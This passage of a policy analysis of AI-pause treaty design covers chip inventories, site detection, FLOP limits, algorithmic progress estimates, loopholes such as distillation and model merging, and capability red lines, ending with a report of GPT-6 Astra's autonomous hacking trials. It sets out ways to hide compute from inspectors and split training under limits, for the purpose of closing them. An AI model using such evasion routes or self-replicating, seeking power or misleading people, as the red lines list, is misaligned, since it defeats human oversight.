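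| H100-equivalents | Power | Chance of finding the site if nobody hides it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very high | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | High | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Uncertain | 1 month | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Low | 10 months | 400 years |

The evidence for these judgements is thin. Scher and colleagues give a similar ranking but don't base it on a test. Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10,000-chip limit from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It identified every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses can't establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

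Electricity records can also help investigators find data centres, which use nearly the same amount of power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and investigators would need electricity companies to cooperate. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts worldwide, few enough to check individually. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts would be much harder to identify, because millions of commercial customers have similar demand.

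Sites are harder to find when a state deliberately hides them. A state could refuse surveillance flights, withhold electricity records or put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Informants become more useful in these cases, but a small site has few employees who could report it.

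Whether these methods are good enough depends on how much training the treaty is meant to stop. In Nautilus, Fithian argues that any discussion of verification must start with the scale of the violation, and the Berkeley group is mainly concerned with runs as large as Astra's. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need four years for a run that large, but it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in three days. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month. Satellites would therefore miss many sites capable of exceeding that limit, and enforcing the draft would depend heavily on records and informants.

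### How large a gap an inventory might leave

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. As Koopmanschap and Barten report, Epoch estimates there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

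Epoch has located the buildings that house just 15% of the total, but it looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. The share could therefore be low even if, as Barnett says, most AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. A government could ask owners where the remaining chips are.

If a million missing chips each matched an H100, they could repeat a run of Astra's size in about two weeks. Even an inventory that found 99% of the 20.2 million chips would miss 202,000, enough to repeat the run in about ten weeks. To do this, someone would have to gather the chips into large sites, which are easier to find, or link many small ones. A million chips scattered among thousands of unrelated owners are therefore less dangerous than 100,000 that one government has hidden in a single place. Inspectors should estimate the largest cluster that could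 still be missing, as well as the share of chips they have found.

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because, as Barnett notes, they may leave no formal sales or financial records. The Institute for Progress estimates that about a fifth of China's computing capacity is smuggled and nearly a quarter is rented abroad. Combining those shares with Epoch's count of 1.12 million chips gives roughly 300,000 smuggled chips if the count includes them, or 400,000 if it doesn't. These figures are only a rough guide, since the shares are of computing capacity rather than of chips. Many of the buyers would have reason to fear prosecution, so an amnesty for chips declared within the 120 days might bring more chips into the register.

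Chinese-made chips would leave a different gap, because foreign suppliers' sales records would not show how many China has made. Inspectors would need access to the factories and their production logs. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, describes a Chinese push to expand production of domestic AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say the country's emerging supply chain already makes some notable ones. If Epoch's figure for China includes these chips, they make up at most one-eighteenth of the world's total.

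Fithian says that China still depends on foreign components and has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI. If he is right, a secret project there would currently have to divert a large part of the country's AI hardware to match an American frontier training run. That would be hard to hide, though it would get easier as Chinese production grew.

### Following a chip from the wafer to the data centre

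An AI chip starts as a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A factory uses light to print circuits on it in layers, and the finest layers need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants support the five-nanometre process used for most AI chips. The factory then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies.

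SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins it to the logic die. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, has no alternative of comparable scale or quality. Once the chips are tested, other companies mount them on boards and install them in servers and racks, which go to the data centre. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and requires expertise that others struggle to reproduce, so nobody is likely to build a secret replacement for these suppliers soon.

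Packaging is probably the best place to count AI chips. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, cites evidence that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Most of what inspectors saw at the packaging stage would therefore be AI chips, whereas at the wafer stage they would have to pick out AI dies from a much larger number made for phones and other products.

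Memory deliveries give inspectors a second way to count chips. Suppose an AI chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers report delivering 8.8 million stacks to a plant that reports finishing one million chips. The plant should have used eight million stacks, and the other 800,000 would be enough for 100,000 undeclared chips, so it would have to show that those stacks were faulty or still in storage. Inspectors would also have to count dies at the wafer stage, because a manufacturer could send some dies to another packaging plant, and a few AI chips don't use stacked memory.

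Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow all these stages and would halt production wherever the inspectors couldn't do so. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally be approved, but sales of the machines that make them would need the consent of every member of the executive council. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip usually becomes obsolete within a few years, but a country that left the treaty with its own factory could go on making chips for much longer.

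Taiwan's status complicates this system, since most of the world's AI chips come from there and many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that chip tracking and factory controls are technically sufficient today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips, and governments could stop production at the few plants that matter if tracking failed. They did not assess the legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

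### Transfers, custody records and destruction

Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips within the country or abroad. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. The technical body could also require custody records showing who held each chip and when, so that investigators would know who last had a missing chip.

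*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining these records with a global registry, identity checks on buyers and location checks on chips after they are sold. Some of this could start before a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify where exported chips are, who has them and how they are used. Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce all of these methods in about a year.

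Records are useful only if they match the actual chips. If an owner replaced 1% of the chips in a large data centre with dummies, inspectors who tested 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. They would need to test whether each chip worked, because a dummy could carry a genuine serial number.

Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report good chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site. The MIRI draft also bans the unauthorised sale of salvaged parts. If the current stock wore out evenly over three years, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of more than 18,000 chips a day, so they would probably need a small number of specialised plants.

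### Whether tracking new chips would be enough

A treaty could follow only new chips and skip the search for old ones, on the grounds that new production will soon exceed the existing stock. If the total doubled every year, today's chips would make up only an eighth of it after three years. Chips also wear out, and Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports technical estimates of one to three years of useful life. Such a treaty would be less intrusive and easier to sign.

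Barnett's analysis shows that this could fail because a violator needs only enough untracked chips for one dangerous training run, so their number matters more than their share of the total. A million hidden chips are about 5% of today's stock and would be 0.6% of a stock eight times as large, but they could do the same amount of training in either case. If each matched an H100 and lasted three years, they could carry out about 75 runs of Astra's size.

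The estimates of useful life are also less reassuring for hidden chips than for commercial ones, because they partly reflect the heat and stress of constant heavy use and partly competition from newer chips that are cheaper to run. A violator could keep spares in storage and would have little reason to care about running costs. A treaty that limited production would also slow the growth in chip supply that was supposed to make the old stock unimportant.

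Barnett agrees that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, which is a good reason to start with them. Every year without tracking adds more chips that authorities would later have to find. Once they were tracking all new production, they would need to search for old chips only once, in a large effort at the start of the treaty.

### Whether factories should keep making AI chips

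The MIRI draft would let chip factories keep operating under monitoring. People could still get chips to run permitted models, and governments would have a reason to join, because countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy chips. The executive council could limit annual production to what was needed for replacements and modest growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that without a limit, the growing stock of chips would let a secret project reach the forbidden capability sooner.

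Scher and colleagues consider ending AI chip production entirely as a fallback if monitoring failed or smuggling got out of control. A ban would be simpler to enforce, since any newly made AI chip would be evidence of a violation, but inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they were making only other chips. It would also gradually reduce people's ability to run permitted models as existing chips wore out. If chips last no more than three years under heavy use, most of today's would fail within that time.

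The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* supports a ban on chip production partly because nobody knows how to stop people from removing the safety training from published weights. This is a serious problem, but a ban would do little about it in the short term, because enough old chips would remain to run published models for years. Barnett points out a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a single cluster of only a few chips.

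A production ban would also meet strong resistance from investors. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, NVIDIA's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One analyst did not expect growth to slow materially, since existing models could keep serving customers during a pause in development. That reassurance would not apply to a production ban, which would stop chipmakers from making their main product.

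### Chips that only run approved models

The hardwired pause is meant to keep the benefits of new chips without adding to training capacity. It relies on training needing operations that inference doesn't. A chip that trains a model must keep its intermediate results, work backwards through them to find a correction for each weight, and write the new values. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the plan, says in Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training. It could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

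The strongest version builds the weights into the chip's circuits, where nobody can change them. The company Taalas already makes such chips, each for a single model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that they produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. They are faster largely because they don't have to fetch the weights from memory for each token.

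*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this removes only part of the work of running a model. The chip must still store and move data about the text it is processing, so it needs some rewritable memory. If designers also let customers store extra weights there to adapt the model, limited post-training would again be possible, so the treaty would need a rule on what that memory may hold.

A less restrictive design would have more memory relative to its arithmetic capacity than an ordinary GPU. Yuan and Long (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that ordinary GPUs have too much arithmetic capacity and too little memory for generating text. The redesigned chip would suit inference better and training less well, so there could be a market for it without a treaty. But an owner with enough of these chips might still be able to train on them, which is why the Berkeley plan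 needs stricter limits.

The cost would depend largely on how quickly states retired the old chips. At the H100's 2025 price, replacing all of the world's 20.2 million AI chips would cost around $630 billion. Owners would have to replace many of them within a few years anyway, so the extra cost of a gradual replacement could be much smaller.

With fixed weights, a serious fault discovered in the model could also make every chip that contains it useless. The Berkeley group notes in Mint that companies have had little reason to buy such chips while frontier models change so often. A pause would make them more attractive, but only to buyers who expected it to last.

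The plan also has a timing problem. New AI hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the hardware already in use takes longer, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If factories stopped making training-capable chips immediately, customers might wait years for replacements. If they continued for three more years while the stock doubled annually, states would have eight times as many old chips to monitor and retire. Limiting production in the meantime would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

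The plan would still need an inventory of existing chips. The Berkeley group concedes that a pause might not hold without a sufficiently complete one, and that factories would need strict monitoring. It also warns that the companies behind the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

Holliday says inference-only chips would prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training successors, but this holds only for training on the new chips. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms through inference alone, and someone could then use the improved methods on hidden older chips. Regulators would therefore have to withhold approval from models capable of such research, even if they were safe in other respects.

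## Setting a limit on training computation

Once inspectors know where the chips are, a treaty has to specify how much training their owners may do. Most drafts that do this set a limit in FLOP, but the limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷, a factor of a million. They vary partly because people disagree about how much training is dangerous, and partly because the limits trigger different measures, ranging from a safety audit to a ban.

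### Why drafters count arithmetic

Many drafters would rather limit what a model can do. Scher and colleagues say they would too, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time tests show that it is dangerous, someone may already have copied it.

A developer can work out a run's FLOP in advance. The rule of six FLOP per weight for each token gives 9 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 50 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens, just under the MIRI draft's ban. If a model uses only part of its weights for each token, the rule counts only that part. Inspectors can check the figure by multiplying the speed of the chips by the running time. A thousand H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit speed would finish this run in about 26 days, so inspectors could ask a developer who had reserved them for three months to explain the extra time.

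Researchers have also found that models become more capable in a fairly regular way as training computation grows, a pattern known as scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore recommends a computation threshold as an "initial filter" for models that deserve closer inspection. But the pattern only describes past results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold written into law is likely to fail.

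The other possible measures have worse problems. The number of weights is easy to count but doesn't reflect how long the developer trained them, and there is no standard measure of data quality. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered memory speed and the links between chips, but judged both too complex and variable to be a clear trigger. FLOP is the best available measure for a rule that has to apply before training starts, as long as the treaty doesn't treat it as a measure of danger.

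### The MIRI draft's limits

Below 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft would let anyone train without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to report each run before it began and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would ban training.

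The ban on post-training starts at a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so nobody could avoid the main limit by taking an existing frontier model and training it for much longer.

The treaty version in the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same numbers but a lighter procedure. A developer could go ahead if the treaty's agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period.

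Many well-known models exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 5 × 10²⁴. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 500 times the limit and close to the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra.

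The post-training ban would also have affected some of these models. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further. Subtracting V3's total from R1's gives several times 10²³ FLOP for this step, although the totals are too rounded for the difference to be certain. If the estimate is right, the draft would have prohibited the step.

Smaller updates would remain possible. For a model with 100 billion weights, a limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow training on about 170 billion tokens, which should be plenty for refreshing its knowledge or repairing its safety training. A model with a trillion weights could be trained on only 17 billion tokens, so the limit is tightest for the largest models. The limit is about 3% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.02% of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

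### What other limits trigger

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), went further than MIRI's. It proposed a ban on developing, possessing or using models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which would now outlaw dozens of models in everyday use. Developers training models with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules, which might include outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

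*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote later, sets much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list them as 10²⁵ for licensing or monitoring and 10²⁷ for a ban. The ban threshold is twice the size of the largest known run, so every current model and a somewhat larger successor would be legal. Under this plan, a halt would require the licensing authority to refuse permission.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues doesn't specify a training computation threshold for audits. National AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and decide how to calculate it. This avoids writing a figure into the treaty that would soon go out of date, but governments would sign without knowing which of their companies the treaty would cover.

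The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but may continue training.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge. It would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models with more than 10²³ FLOP, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

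| Proposal or law | Limit in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10²¹ | Safety rules apply |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on development, possession and use |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring |
| | 10²³ | Ban on post-training |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on any training run |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Only an international laboratory may train |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban for everyone |
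| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | Licensing or monitoring |
| | 10²⁷ | Ban on training |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Left to safety institutes | Audits and a possible pause |

### How a fixed limit loses its grip

A limit on FLOP restricts arithmetic, and researchers keep getting more capability out of the same arithmetic. Suppose a treaty fixes its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP when the largest existing model has taken 5 × 10²⁶, a gap of 500 times. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run at the limit will match that model after t years, where

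t = ln 500 / ln r

States could instead keep lowering the ban threshold so that models trained at the limit never became more capable. The last column of the table shows how soon the threshold would then reach 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft currently requires no report for a run of that size, and 16 undeclared H100s could finish one in about a week at 8-bit precision.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | A run at 10²⁴ matches the largest model after | A ban that kept pace would reach 10²² after |
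|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

Barnett points out that if this trend continues, a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could then no longer prevent one by controlling computation. The research restrictions in the MIRI draft are meant to slow the trend. All the times in the table assume that the trend continues at its past rate, but researchers have measured that rate in several ways and got very different results.

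The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law that predicts a model's error, L, from its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens it trained on, D:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that would remain however large the model was, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. The study then treats N and D as if they grew by a fixed percentage each year, so a newer model behaves like an older one with more weights and more text. The growth rate that best fits the data gives the rate of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with Dario Amodei's guess of about four times a year and an estimate of about three times a year based on the prices of open models.

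This figure covers only the first training run, so it leaves out gains from post-training. It also averages over sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. That equals almost two years of progress at the average rate. A treaty's inspectors might have little warning of another such jump.

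For the figure of six, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, C. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the training computation, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because within each family the size varied while the methods stayed the same. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

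The weak point is k, a yearly rate estimated from just twelve models. One Llama family gives a rate of about four and another about twenty. The full range is 1 to 50, and at a rate of 1 the limit would never lose its effect.

The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. For each level of capability it examined, the paper fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The computation required fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. But the factors for individual lines ranged from 2 to about 30,000 a year, and some lines rested on only two or three models. The paper's own forecast was a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

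One critic replied that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to inference. Both would make progress look faster than it is. But the critic disagreed more with the method than with the forecast, and predicted that the computation needed to match a leading DeepSeek model on the test index would fall by a factor of about thirteen in the following year.

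Drafters who need a single planning figure could use the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included. The author gives an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50 times a year. At the tenfold rate, a run at the MIRI limit would match the largest model after 2.7 years, and the 80% range gives 1.6 to 9 years. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they spend on post-training.

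A limit would last longer if algorithmic progress depends on scale, because a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would then also stop some of that progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress came from running a few designs at ever larger scale. According to Epoch AI, the experiments found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently kept improving without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

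The higher rates may be the right ones for the first 500-fold gap. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because a developer knows that it can be done and can train on the existing model's answers. Developers would still have this help under a treaty that left today's models in use. Once a model trained at the limit had caught up with today's best models, there would be no stronger model to copy, and progress would probably slow towards the lower rates.

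Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Even at the lowest of the four rates, the cost of training a model to a given level would fall by about three quarters each year, so more people could afford a forbidden run, and they would need fewer chips to carry it out.

### What to count

A limit also needs rules for counting operations in different number formats. The MIRI draft counts either a run's actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations at 32 bits would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and break the ban. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits would also break it, because its actual count is higher than its 16-bit equivalent. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. If its parties converted by bit length,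 they would count the 8-bit run as only 4 × 10²³ operations and allow it.

The draft's bans apply to each training run, and its definitions don't specify whether several runs on one model are added together. A developer could post-train a model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, stop, and do the same again the next month. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a framework for applying the EU AI Act to cumulative computation. A treaty should also count cumulative computation, with a record kept of all the training each model has had.

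Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run but doesn't specify which operations count. If a model writes ten tokens for every one it learns from, producing the text takes more than three-quarters of the operations. The treaty should therefore count the operations used to write and score the attempts as well as those that change the weights.

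In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says distillation "decouples" what a model can do from the original training run.

Suppose a student with 10 billion weights trains on a trillion tokens written by a teacher with 200 billion weights. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Writing the text takes 4 × 10²³. If the teacher itself took 5 × 10²⁶ to train, the treatment of the student under the MIRI draft's limits depends entirely on the counting rule:

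| What the treaty counts | Total in FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| The student's training and the writing of the text | 4.6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| The same total, treated as post-training of the teacher | 4.6 × 10²³ | Banned |
| All of this and the teacher's training | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned |

Counting the teacher model's training computation toward the student's limit would forbid almost any use of a frontier model's answers as training data, even to make a small translation program. Treating distillation as post-training of the teacher is a better compromise, because it would allow small student models but stop a developer from copying most of a frontier model's ability into a new one.

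**Generated training data.** The same rule could cover text, exercises or computer code that a model generates for later use in training. Developers might reuse one dataset for many models, so each run's total should include all the computation used to produce the dataset. Otherwise, they could divide that computation among a hundred runs, making each share negligible. Data bought from a supplier is harder to count because the buyer may not know which model generated it. Inspectors could require a record of the data's origin and assume a large amount of computation where there is no record. They would have to ignore the machine-written text on ordinary websites, since nobody can trace all of it.

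Engineers can merge trained models by averaging their weights. Averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes a few hundred billion operations, which an H100 can perform in well under a second. This may not meet the MIRI draft's definition of a training run, since it involves no search or learning. A developer could train ten copies of a model on different subjects, spend 9 × 10²² FLOP on each, and merge them. Each run would stay under the post-training limit, but their total would be nine times the limit. The merged model's training total should therefore include the computation used to train all the models merged into it, with any shared training counted once.

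**Inference.** Letting a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer, can improve its results without changing its weights. *Beyond Training* notes that no existing threshold regime counts this extra computation. It suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴, the MIRI limit, in one that uses inference heavily. These figures are illustrative rather than experimental, but a hundredfold reduction in training computation would undo much of what the limit was supposed to achieve.

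*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. Adding the inference used on a single problem to the training total would make little difference. If a model with 100 billion weights wrote 10,000 thousand-token attempts at a problem, it would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is one five-hundred-thousandth of 10²⁴. If regulators counted all the inference that customers use, a popular model would eventually cross any limit just by answering questions. Regulators could instead cap the computation available for a single task, or test each model with a generous amount of inference before approving it. Testing is more practical, but it means judging the model by its abilities.

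With these rules, a FLOP count would cover most of the known ways around a limit on training. It would also depend more heavily on honest records, because it would require a model's whole history, including work done by other companies, rather than just which chips were used in one run and for how long.

### How low to set it

The MIRI draft argues that the limit should be low because nobody knows where danger starts and a limit set too high might never be corrected. States have also accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

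Models trained with hundreds of times more than 10²⁴ FLOP are already in use, so a new run just above that level would pose little danger today. After several more years of progress, however, the same amount of computation could produce a dangerous model. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, making the limit ten times lower delays that point by one year. A legal run could match the largest current model after 2.7 years under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.7 years under a limit of 10²⁵. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, the extra delay would be about two years, and if it fell sixtyfold, about seven months.

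The limit would gain time, but it would also prevent anyone from replacing existing models with new ones of the same size trained on current knowledge. People could keep using the existing models. Countries without a strong model of their own would lose the chance to build one close to DeepSeek-R1, while the United States and China would keep theirs. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. These exceptions would allow much of the useful work to continue, but applicants would have a strong incentive to describe a general model as a medical one, so each approval should restrict the training data and the finished model's uses.

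The monitoring threshold may do more everyday harm than the ban. A model with one billion weights, small enough to run on a phone, reaches 10²² FLOP after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. Under the MIRI draft, a university training one would need American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs of this size matter mainly because they can warn of better training methods, and the authorities could get most of that information from a simple declaration and a test of the finished model. The treaty could require the inspectors' approval only from 10²³ FLOP, so they could concentrate on runs at least ten times as large.

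For a treaty meant to halt development, a ban on training above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP is defensible, and the choice depends on how much the parties value a year of delay. A ban above 10²⁷ FLOP would not halt development, because developers could legally train a model with twice the computation used for the largest known today and could also improve their methods. 10²⁷ could work as the upper limit in a treaty that relied on licensing, but the licensing authority would need its own way to decide when a model is too capable.

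## Defining dangerous capabilities in treaty terms

A licensing authority could base that decision on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability and sets a duty or a ban for any model that tests show to have it. Scientists, politicians and companies have proposed many thresholds, but few are precise enough for two governments that distrust each other to agree on whether a particular model has met them.

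### What a capability threshold needs

To bind states, a threshold needs a described ability, a test for it, someone to run the test, a pass mark and a consequence. Drink-driving laws have all of these. Their purpose is to keep unfit drivers off the road, but the police measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, using an approved device. A driver who exceeds the legal limit loses their licence, and nobody has to prove that they would have crashed.

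Passing a test for dangerous capabilities counts against a model, because it shows that the model can do what worries the drafters. States would therefore use any gap in the treaty's wording to argue that their own models had failed. If the treaty doesn't name a test, a state can pick one that its model fails, and if it doesn't name a tester, developers will examine their own models. If it doesn't set a consequence, nothing has to happen when a model passes.

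### Superintelligence and red lines

The book version defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it bans anyone from building one. But no tester could check for this ability directly, and the result would also depend on how well people defended themselves. The treaty therefore presumes that a developer who breaks its limits without authorisation was trying to build ASI, so inspectors need to prove only that a training run was too large. This is sensible drafting, but it relies entirely on the FLOP limit, and the presumption would not cover someone who built a dangerous system within the limits.

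The broader definition, AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, is easier to test but also easier to evade. A model that outperformed every expert in science, strategy and programming would not meet it if the model was mediocre at one kind of puzzle.

Red lines are usually narrower. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that listed five. No AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead people about whether it can do these things. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but left the choice to the negotiators.

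The Beijing list mixes abilities with conduct. Before a model is released, testers can check whether it can help with a weapon. Whether it will seek power depends on how it behaves in situations that testers may not think of. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI adds a third kind of rule, which restricts what armed forces do with a model, whatever its abilities. All three kinds may be worth having, but only a rule about abilities can work as a capability threshold. Even for abilities, the Beijing statement has no test, tester or pass mark, and governments could argue for years about what "substantially" means. The body proposed in the September 2026 call for control of frontier models could supply these if governments gave it the power.

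Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed other proposals. One group would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk, but "unacceptable" would still need a definition. The proposal from PauseAI, a campaign group, includes models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. Naming a model is useful because testers can give it and the new model the same tasks. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a limit at its level would now cover most models in commercial use.

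### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack

AI companies have written more complete thresholds, because their own staff have to apply them before a release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical level for cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
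- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached this level, the first model to do so, and it released Astra two days later.

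The most direct evidence came from two trials described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are further instances of a model that work on parts of the task. In one trial, it broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, which Astra took another 12 hours to defeat. In the other trial, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

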